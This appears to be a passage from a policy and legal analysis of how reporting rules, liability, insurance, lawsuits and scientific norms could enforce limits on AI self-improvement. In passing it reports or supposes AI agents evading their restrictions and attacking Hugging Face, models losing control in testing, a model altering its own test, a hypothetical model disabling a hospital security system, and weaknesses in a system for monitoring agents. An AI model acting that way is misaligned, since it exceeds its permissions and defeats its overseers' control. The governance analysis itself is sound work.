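| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others; regulators or other bodies | The developer notifies a regulator; staff send near misses to a body that cannot punish |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and security if a model or training method leaks |
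| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or actual harm | Hazards and near misses, without waiting for harm |
| Compulsion | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory notices, voluntary reports of near misses |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing information, publication, audit or regulatory action | A prompt audit, then anonymised lessons for other developers |

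The fourth row shows why the existing laws miss the successor in the example. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so. A hazard comes earlier and is a condition of the system that could lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. A more capable model that nobody has supervised is a hazard from the day it exists, but SB 53 mostly requires reports only after an incident.

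A good trigger for mandatory reporting would be an event that leaves a date in the company's records. METR found it particularly useful to know the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, because from then on the model could help develop its successor. A law could require developers to file a notice on that day for any model that outperformed their previous best, so that nobody would have to decide what counts as self-improvement.

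A further notice could cover the degree of automation. For example, a company could have to report any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations if a model chose the design and no named employee examined and approved it beforehand. Such a run would take about a month on a thousand of the chips described earlier, so the rule would not cover everyday experiments. The limit should apply to the total for a project, because a company might otherwise split one large run into a hundred small ones. A company might also have an employee approve a design without examining it, which the authority could test for by asking the employee to explain the design.

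Measures of pace could serve as a backstop, but their results arrive late. METR's comparison needed a year of benchmark scores, enough time for four generations in the 90-day timeline. The standard of proof matters as much as the numerical threshold. If Anthropic had been legally required to report once it was more likely than not that progress had doubled, its private estimate in August would not have required a report. If it had been required to report once doubling was plausible, it would have had to do so in August, 88 days before it announced that it had met its threshold. The looser standard suits a warning, because a mistaken notice would only lead to an unnecessary audit.

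Developers should not be able to redefine the trigger for reporting, because a regulator that relied on a company's own threshold could never be sure it would stay the same. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research between its February and August reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any frontier laboratory to change or ignore a threshold it has technically crossed if the crossing seems harmless, but also to act on an obvious danger that falls short of a threshold.

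In a near miss, a model might try to start a training run without permission and fail because its account lacks access, or a run might pass two stages before someone notices that the reviewers are away. These events do no harm but reveal which safeguards are weak. They are far more common than disasters, so an authority can learn from them sooner.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would use up about 3 per cent of a 90-day generation, and California's 15-day deadline about 17 per cent. Both periods begin when the company discovers the incident, which may be long after it happened. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had got round their restrictions in July. If it had then taken the full 15 days to report this, California might not have learned of the incident until about four weeks after it happened. The same summer, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its misuse filters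 that it had failed to notice for eleven months.

If a reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an event, the company has an incentive not to look. Bot Mutiny notes that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI has since announced that it patched those affecting its live systems. One remedy for the incentive problem would be to count the deadline from when the company's logs first recorded the event, even if nobody had read them, which would give the company a reason to read its logs.

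Reports of near misses could go to a national laboratory or a university centre rather than to an emergency services office or CAISI. Few staff at an emergency services office could judge whether a reviewer had understood a training run. CAISI has the expertise, but under the SAFE AI Act it would also set binding limits on developers, so engineers would be reluctant to admit mistakes to it.

A report on how a model improved its successor could help a competitor do the same, so Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions has some merit. It justifies withholding the details from the public, but not from an authority with secure premises. If the law had required Anthropic to send such an authority the private version of its August report, officials would have known in August what the public partly learned in November. SB 53 already keeps incident reports and the summaries on internal use out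 of public records.

The European Code offers a model for follow-up. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving it. For self-improvement, four weeks is a third of a generation, so a regulator would probably want to visit in the first week and would need the power to pause the work while it investigated.

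### Punishment and candour

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems work both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them. Learning requires people to admit mistakes early and in detail, and they have little reason to do so if whoever receives the report can fine them for what they admit.

The developer in the earlier example faces a $1 billion fine for a violation and a 15 per cent chance of getting caught. Once it has broken the rule, staying silent costs it $150 million on average, while reporting the violation costs the full $1 billion. SB 53's penalty for failing to report, at most $1 million, makes almost no difference. To make reporting cheaper than silence, the law would have to add about $5.7 billion to the fine for companies that hid a violation, or cut the fine by at least 85 per cent for those that reported one.

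The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a discount of that size need not weaken deterrence. If a company that confesses pays slightly less than $150 million, anyone contemplating a violation still expects to lose about $150 million, as before, but the authority learns of the violation from the company instead of having to find it. In this example, $150 million was already far too little to deter a $20 billion gain, and the discount does not change that.

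Publicity may do more than the fine to discourage companies from reporting. In the earlier example, the developer stood to lose $70 billion in share value if a violation became public but only $21 billion on average if it kept quiet. A company that expected its report to become public would therefore stay silent whatever the discount. If the authority kept reports confidential and only one in ten leaked, the expected loss from reporting would be $7 billion. But a listed company may still have to tell its investors about a violation serious enough to move the share price, and plaintiffs might obtain the report for a lawsuit.

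Aviation has the longest experience of this conflict. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began receiving the reports instead.

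NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they share what they have learned. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA discovers a violation by other means, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for someone who sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver also excludes accidents and crimes, and it covers only inadvertent violations by people with no other violation in the previous five years.

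These limits would work quite well for AI. An engineer who forgot to book a reviewer, or who noticed too late that a model had changed its own test, could report the mistake and keep their job. A manager who deliberately broke the law by letting a model build its successor would get no protection. The ten-day limit would discourage people from waiting to see whether anyone had noticed.

The small number of companies is a greater obstacle to anonymous reporting. Thousands of airline pilots make similar mistakes, so an anonymous report could come from any of them. But perhaps five laboratories could train a frontier model, and a description of the chips or the method might identify the one responsible. A neutral body would have to publish much less detail than NASA does, which would make the lessons less useful to other developers.

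Reporting rates vary widely. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one, and reports from air traffic staff alone make up 7 per cent of the total. Bird strikes are easy to recognise and rarely the pilot's fault.

Hospitals are far worse at reporting incidents. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared the medical records of Medicare patients harmed in hospital with the hospitals' incident-reporting systems, and found that staff had reported only 14 per cent of the events. In 62 per cent of cases staff did not think the event needed reporting, and in most of the rest they usually reported such events but had not done so this time. Immunity would not solve the main cause of this under-reporting, which was disagreement about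 what counts as an incident.

This difference affects what an authority can infer when it receives no report. If it initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a company has broken a limit, and companies report violations as reliably as pilots report bird strikes, the absence of a report lowers that estimate to about 2 per cent. If companies report as reliably as hospital staff do, the estimate falls only to 18 per cent. A model that trains its successor during normal work is currently much more like the hospital case, because nothing crashes and no one has settled what to call it.

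## Could the threat of damages stop a developer?

A developer that keeps quiet about a violation can still be sued if its system later hurts someone. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets injured people claim damages from whoever is responsible. In an American lawsuit, they can also demand internal records that no regulator has seen. The developer's legal risk depends first on what the claimant must prove.

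### One accident, three kinds of claim

Suppose a developer lets one AI system, Model A, design and train its successor, Model B, and nobody reviews the work. The developer sells B to a hospital group as an agent that maintains computer networks. B disables a security system that was slowing it down. The network fails, a patient dies and the hospital group loses $30 million.

| Kind of claim | What the claimant must prove | Hardest point here |
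|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care and took less than reasonable care, which caused a foreseeable kind of harm | That a human review would have caught the flaw |
| Product liability | Model B was a product, it was defective when the developer supplied it, and the defect caused the harm | What a safer Model B would have looked like |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is abnormally dangerous and caused the kind of harm that makes it so | That training an AI system belongs in the same class as blasting |

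In a negligence case, American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. If reviewing A's work would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 to 1 per cent, it would have prevented an expected $4 million of harm, so skipping it was careless. The developer could not escape liability just by showing that its competitors also skip such reviews. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was held liable for not providing a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. The paper argues that voluntary safety standards for AI already carry some legal force, since a court can use them to judge what was reasonable.

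Causation is harder to prove, because the family of the dead patient must show that a review would more likely than not have prevented the accident. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of such flaws, the developer pays in full, but if they catch 40 per cent, it pays nothing, even though its carelessness made the death more likely. Models that people have trained also get round security systems, so the developer can argue that B would have done the same with a human designer.

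The evidence may also be missing. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an analysis of corporate duties, warns that each cycle of self-modification can overwrite the records that connect a model's output to a decision and a responsible person. After three or four generations, it may be impossible to tell which model introduced a flaw.

Foreseeability is easier to prove than it may seem, because a claimant only has to show that the developer should have foreseen this general kind of harm, not the particular night or security system involved. AI companies have warned for years that their models might escape control, so surprise is a weak defence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* applies this reasoning to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable"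 because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

Product liability moves attention from the developer's conduct to the product. In principle the family need not show carelessness, but for a faulty design many American states require proof that a reasonable safer design existed, which reopens much of the argument about carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in a model bill for state legislatures, says courts have been inconsistent in applying product law to software and AI. According to the Institute's summary, the bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer and list what makes an AI model defective, including poor mechanisms for human control. Product law of any kind fits poorly when a developer uses a model only internally, because nobody has supplied the model to anyone. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and under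 test.

Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a bystander hit by rubble from a dynamite blast and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. He thinks frontier AI development should be subject to the same rule. The family would not then have to prove what a review would have found. They would still have to connect B to the death, and no settled American precedent applies strict liability to AI training.

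### A violation without a victim

All three claims require an injury. If B had maintained the hospital's network without trouble, nobody could have claimed anything for the unsupervised training, because training a successor harms no one by itself. A developer pays ordinary damages only after an accident, so the threat of them deters the forbidden act only to the extent that the act might lead to one.

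Damages can deter a developer even if most violations go unpunished. If one unsupervised successor in a hundred causes $1 billion of harm, and the developer always pays for it, each violation costs the developer $10 million on average. That equals the expected harm, so the developer has a good reason to take care. But this calculation holds only if claimants always win and the developer can always pay.

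### When the loss is larger than the company

A company worth $50 billion might build a self-improving system that causes a loss of $1 trillion. The company can lose only what it has, so it would bear at most a twentieth of that loss. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof for the part it cannot pay.

If the chance of the disaster is 1 per cent, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $500 million. Suppose having people review every successor would cost $1 billion and halve the risk. The review would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the company's expected payment by only $250 million, so a company that thought only about damages would skip it. Strict liability would make payment more certain but would not increase the amount the company could pay.

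The $1.4 trillion developer in the earlier examples may be unable to pay for a disaster, because most of its value consists of investors' expectations about future AI products, which would probably collapse afterwards. If the disaster were human extinction, no court would be left to award damages. Ordinary lawsuits can also use up a company's assets before any disaster happens, and a company close to bankruptcy has less to fear from one more judgment. In October 2026, after eight states sued OpenAI over harm to its users, *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, described bankruptcy as "now in the picture".

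### Making small accidents pay for large ones

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that compensation would be impossible. He therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident whose victims can be compensated, the developer should pay punitive damages on top of that compensation for the catastrophe it had risked.

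A simple formula captures the idea:

*D* = *e* × *U* ÷ *p*

Here *D* is the punitive award and *U* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer made its decision. The chance that the decision leads to a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit is *p*. As in Polinsky and Shavell's ideal fine, dividing by *p* makes up for the times when the developer pays nothing. The last term, *e*, measures how closely the risk of a smaller accident is connected to the risk of a catastrophe. If *e* is 0.5, a precaution that makes small accidents 10 per cent less likely makes the catastrophe 5 per cent less likely.

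In the hospital case, suppose the $50 billion developer ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of the $1 trillion loss. It could have paid only $50 billion, leaving $950 billion uncovered, so *U* is one-thousandth of that, or $950 million. If *p* is 10 per cent and *e* is 0.5, the punitive award is $4.75 billion. The award raises the developer's expected cost of going ahead, which includes its share of the catastrophe and the $30 million hospital claim, from about $53 million to about $528 million.

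The formula also gives the developer the right incentive to take care. A precaution that cut small accidents by 10 per cent would reduce the developer's expected punitive bill by $47.5 million, and would reduce the uncovered risk to the public by the same amount (5 per cent of $950 million).

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his article, acknowledges that his prescriptions are much more controversial than his account of existing law. One problem is that the Constitution limits punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in this example is about 158 times the hospital's loss. The court added in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, but Weil's award would punish a risk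 to all of those people. States also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious, reckless or similarly serious misconduct, though a legislature could change that rule more easily than it could change the Constitution.

A court would also have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. If one expert witness put it at one in 10,000 and another at one in 100, the award could be anywhere from $475 million to $47.5 billion. Paying the higher amount would take almost everything the company owns, and if the estimated risk were any greater, the company would be judgment-proof again.

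Another objection is that developers might prevent the small accidents and leave the large danger alone. The developer could train B never to touch hospital security systems without correcting its general tendency to disable whatever slows it down. Weil accepts that this is a real problem and, in a reply to a reader of the summary, proposes giving heavy weight to *e*, the term in the formula for the connection between the two dangers. He would allow punitive damages only so far as the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. That removes the reward for a fix that prevents only the smaller harm. But where such a fix is the cheapest one, *e* is close to zero and so are the punitive damages, which then give the developer almost no reason to reduce the larger danger.

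The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. That assumption may be reasonable for a model like B, which makes mistakes its customers can see. It is less safe for a model produced by several unsupervised generations, which might be capable enough to avoid being caught until it could do harm too great to compensate.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, the risk that developers impose on other people. His case is good for the general safety of AI products, because developers know far more than regulators about which precautions work. It is weaker for red lines, because damages allow a company to cross the line and pay.

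### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A legislature could require developers to buy insurance before they begin. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines Weil's more recent framework, which combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

A clear advantage of using insurance to enforce a limit on self-improvement is that the developer pays before anyone is hurt. Suppose the law required $50 billion of cover. An insurer that saw a 1 per cent annual chance of a total loss would charge at least $500 million a year. If human review of each successor cut the chance to 0.2 per cent, the premium could fall to $100 million, saving the developer $400 million a year. The insurer would have a commercial reason to check that the reviews took place, including where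 the state does not. The requirement would have to apply from the start of internal use. Khanna's plan requires cover before a model's release, which would be too late for a successor that never leaves the laboratory.

Insurers probably could not provide enough cover. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against the leading developers. Insurers also have no history of such disasters to base premiums on.

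The nuclear industry faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every American reactor operator must carry insurance, and the law caps the industry's total liability for an accident. Today each site carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the American limit. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm.

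The shared fund is more promising for AI than the cap. Suppose five frontier developers each had to contribute $20 billion after a disaster at any one of them, and each had a 1 per cent chance of causing one in a given year. Each company would expect to pay about $1 billion a year, $800 million of it for disasters at its competitors. It would therefore have a strong reason to find out whether a competitor was letting models train their successors unsupervised. American reactor operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants for a similar reason after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. AI companies would be more reluctant, because they compete directly and an inspector could learn a training method. The fund in this example would also cover only $100 billion of the $1 trillion loss.

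### Europe's new rules

The European Union has the most developed law on harm from AI products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The Directive also makes causation easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows they are likely. The developer may then try to prove the opposite. If the hospital in the example were in Germany, the patient's family could win without learning which generation of models introduced the flaw. The hospital group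 could not use the Directive, because only individuals can claim under it.

A developer can still escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for self-improvement, because it becomes more plausible as models do more of the work of designing their successors. EU countries may withhold it for some kinds of product. The Directive also does not cover a successor model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory.

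The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the hospital group. It covered claims based on fault, including claims by companies. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a developer's breach of its duty of care caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, so the group would have to rely on German negligence law, with its ordinary burden of proof.

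### American bills that add liability, and bills that remove it

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI disasters, so claimants depend mostly on state tort law. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act has a liability clause, but its limits on self-improvement could matter just as much in court. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself, or at least as evidence of it. If CAISI set a required level of human oversight and the developer in the example ignored it, the family would no longer need to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done, but they would still have to prove causation. How much the Act helped claimants would also depend on whether Congress left state tort claims in place.

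The Trump America AI Act, another discussion draft, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm and make them liable if they failed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That would move federal law towards product liability, which again applies to harm that has already happened.

The Future of Life Institute went further in July 2026 with its main proposal, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that any state could adopt. According to the institute's guide to the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. A developer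 could never argue in its defence that the model acted on its own, which would be the most obvious excuse for a company whose model had trained another without supervision. Each developer in a chain would be liable for the whole loss, and contracts that passed a developer's liability on to its customers would be void.

The bill has two weaknesses as a way to enforce a limit on self-improvement. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a self-improving system might build an equally dangerous successor with fewer. More seriously, it applies only to very large losses, which companies are least able to pay for. It would probably not cover the hospital accident, although Weil's method depends on smaller accidents like this one. The Future of Life Institute's earlier *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) was better suited to such accidents. It proposed presuming that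 the developer was negligent when a less advanced general-purpose system caused harm, unless the developer could show otherwise.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, according to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would offer a conditional shield to developers that disclose how they train and specify their models,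 according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

A shield of this kind could still help enforce a limit under the right conditions. A legislature could, for instance, protect only developers whose staff had reviewed every successor, which is a much stronger condition than publishing a report. A developer would then have to keep good records of these reviews, because it would lose its protection if it could not prove they had happened.

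### Suits that do not wait for an accident

Courts can also order a defendant to stop doing something. This order, called an injunction, can apply to the training itself, and a company that disobeys it is in contempt of court.

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked the San Francisco Superior Court for an injunction to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement.

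A practice is normally "unlawful" under this statute because it breaks some other law, and no other law yet forbids self-improvement. The nonprofits therefore also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health or safety. They cite past incidents as well as future dangers. To win, they would have to persuade a judge to prohibit something that the legislature has so far only debated. They also have to show that they themselves have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made that easier in 2023 by allowing an organisation to count staff time diverted to dealing with the practice. No court had ruled on the case by mid-November.

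State attorneys general do not have to show a loss of their own. In October eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that at least some of the states want a court to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. This is the closest any government has come to asking a court to limit self-improvement. The restriction would bind only one company, and there is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned.

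Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026) reported that Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked in September for a temporary injunction against new models without independent guardrails. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. The request may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Still, the pause is closer to what supporters of a limit want than anything that has yet coincided with a fine or award of damages.

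California's suit against OpenAI, which Scripps News reported on 17 November in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), seeks an injunction and civil penalties. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed the state's investigation. The statute allows up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the maximum penalty for 80 would be $200,000. If it counted one violation for each Californian who had read a misleading promise of safety, the maximum for a million readers would be $2.5 billion. Penalties for deception can therefore be far larger than penalties for the dangerous act, and a company can avoid the larger penalties by making no promises about safety.

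These suits may end in settlements, which could include limits on self-improvement that no legislature has passed. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to end claims by nearly every state, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But in those cases the states said Meta had already harmed teenagers, and the company settled only after a trial had begun.

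Liability can also discourage restraint. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so a company that wants to hold back only if its competitors do may need a statute that requires or permits the limit.

### Directors' duty of oversight

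Shareholders can also go to court, without waiting for an injured member of the public to sue. Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight. If directors breach this duty and the company suffers a loss, such as a fine, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. The directors may then have to compensate the company personally.

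The duty comes from a 1996 case called *Caremark*. According to Stanford Law School, directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring its warnings. The shareholders must present specific facts showing bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty and were not just careless.

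In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, shareholders sued the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2019 because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk for such a company. But after hackers used the software company SolarWinds to break into its customers' networks, the courts dismissed a similar claim against its directors because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor an ordinary business risk when the company has broken no law.

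Stanford Law School argues that self-improvement could be treated like food safety if three conditions hold: the system makes lasting changes to how it improves itself, the changes build on one another, and people have little control over the process. No court has yet agreed. Shareholders would have the strongest case if somebody had warned the directors that a design would make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors had approved it anyway. Company officers owe a similar duty within their own areas, so a head of research who concealed such a warning from the board could also be liable.

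A binding limit would make these suits much easier to win. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even when doing so is profitable. If California enacted its cap and a board learned that the laboratory was exceeding it, doing nothing would look very much like bad faith. SB 53 already has some of this effect for a large developer that breaches its own published framework. Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect certain board records if they have credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing, which could reveal a violation without anyone inspecting chips or code.

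The duty is mainly to stay informed, though, and a board could satisfy it without stopping anything. Where no law forbids self-improvement, directors who received excellent monthly reports on a fully automated research programme, discussed them carefully and let it continue would probably not be liable. Directors' personal financial risk is also smaller than it seems. When Boeing's directors settled an oversight case over two fatal crashes for $237.5 million in 2021, insurers paid.

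### Does liability discourage useful research?

Critics of strict liability point out that a developer pays for all the harm it causes but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose an automated research project would earn its developer $10 billion, bring $30 billion of benefits to everyone else, mostly through new medicines, and cause $15 billion of expected harm. The project would be worth $25 billion to society. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $5 billion and would cancel it.

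Vaccines are an example of this danger. In the 1980s lawsuits drove most American makers of the whooping-cough vaccine out of the market, although it prevented many more deaths than it caused. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without anyone having to prove fault. Medical implants are another example. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that when the makers of certain plastics faced a sudden rise in liability risk, innovation fell sharply among the companies that used those plastics in implants.

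In a separate study, Galasso and Luo found evidence that liability can also encourage innovation. Patents for medical devices became less common after American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, which gives inventors a reason to develop it. Liability for self-improvement might similarly increase demand for tools that let people understand and review what one model has done to another.

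Supporters of the Future of Life Institute's bill can also reply that it exempts universities, infrastructure providers and companies that only use the models, so it would avoid the problem with the plastics suppliers. A developer whose research harms nobody would owe nothing. A government could subsidise the project in the example for the medicines it produces and still make the developer pay for the harm, so the developer would still have a reason to take care. This works in theory, but Congress would have to vote for the subsidy.

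The threat of damages could also discourage safety testing. Under negligence law, a developer that tests its models thoroughly creates documents that a claimant can later use to show it knew of the danger, so its lawyers may advise it to test less. Strict liability largely removes this problem, because the developer pays whether or not it knew, and tests that prevent an accident save it money. Punitive damages bring some of the problem back, since a jury is likely to award more if it learns that the developer ignored an internal warning.

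## Can scientists hold one another to the limit?

Lawsuits have little effect on university researchers, who have little money to lose and would be exempt under some liability bills. But their careers depend on colleagues, who review their papers, award their grants and decide whether to hire them. Colleagues can therefore end a researcher's career without a lawsuit if the researcher breaks a norm, meaning a shared expectation about what members of a profession will and won't do.

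Scientists can hold one another to the limit only if most of the profession believes the forbidden work is dangerous, since otherwise few will bother to punish it. Colleagues must also be able to see violations, and those who disapprove must control something the violator wants, such as money, publication or a job.

Belief in the danger also changes what each side wants to do in the first place. In October 2026 the game theorist Vincent Conitzer attended a meeting run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, where some participants likened the race to self-improving AI to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Others at the meeting thought the comparison inaccurate, according to Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*

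An example with invented numbers shows how both camps could be right. Of two laboratories, the first to build gains 10 points and the other loses 10. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. If there is a disaster, each loses 100 points instead. A disaster is equally likely whether one laboratory builds or both do.

| What the laboratories do | Average result for laboratory A if the risk of disaster is 5% | If the risk is 20% |
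|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | +4.5 | −12 |
| Only B builds | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both build | −5 | −20 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, A does better by building whether or not B does, so only a penalty would stop it. At 20 per cent, A prefers to hold back if B does, and would build only if it thought B was more than 60 per cent likely to be building. A's preference changes at a risk of about 9 per cent. Above that, evidence that others are holding back can remove much of the need for punishment.

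### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists warned him that the bacterium might spread, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of gene-splicing experiment until they understood the hazards. Several signatories were giving up work of their own. As far as anyone knows, no one broke the moratorium.

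About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for riskier ones, and to keep deferring the most dangerous. The next year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines. A university that ignored them could lose its NIH money. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants and his post as head of a division after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's permission.

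The guidelines did not bind companies that spent their own money. Congress considered several bills to extend them to industry but passed none, and most companies complied voluntarily. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most worked in public institutions, and that this was no longer so. AI is further from the conditions of the 1970s than biology was in 2008, since many of its leading researchers work for companies that are racing one another.

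### Embryo editing

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create genetically edited babies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, nevertheless edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born in 2018.

Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's attempt to create gene-edited babies before it became public. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. He disapproved in a private email, asked not to hear more about it, and remained an adviser until the news broke. At Stanford, Matthew Porteus tried to talk He out of the plan, and Stephen Quake urged him to get ethical approval. None of them spoke out publicly. It wasn't clear which authority they could have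 told, and whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report their own employer.

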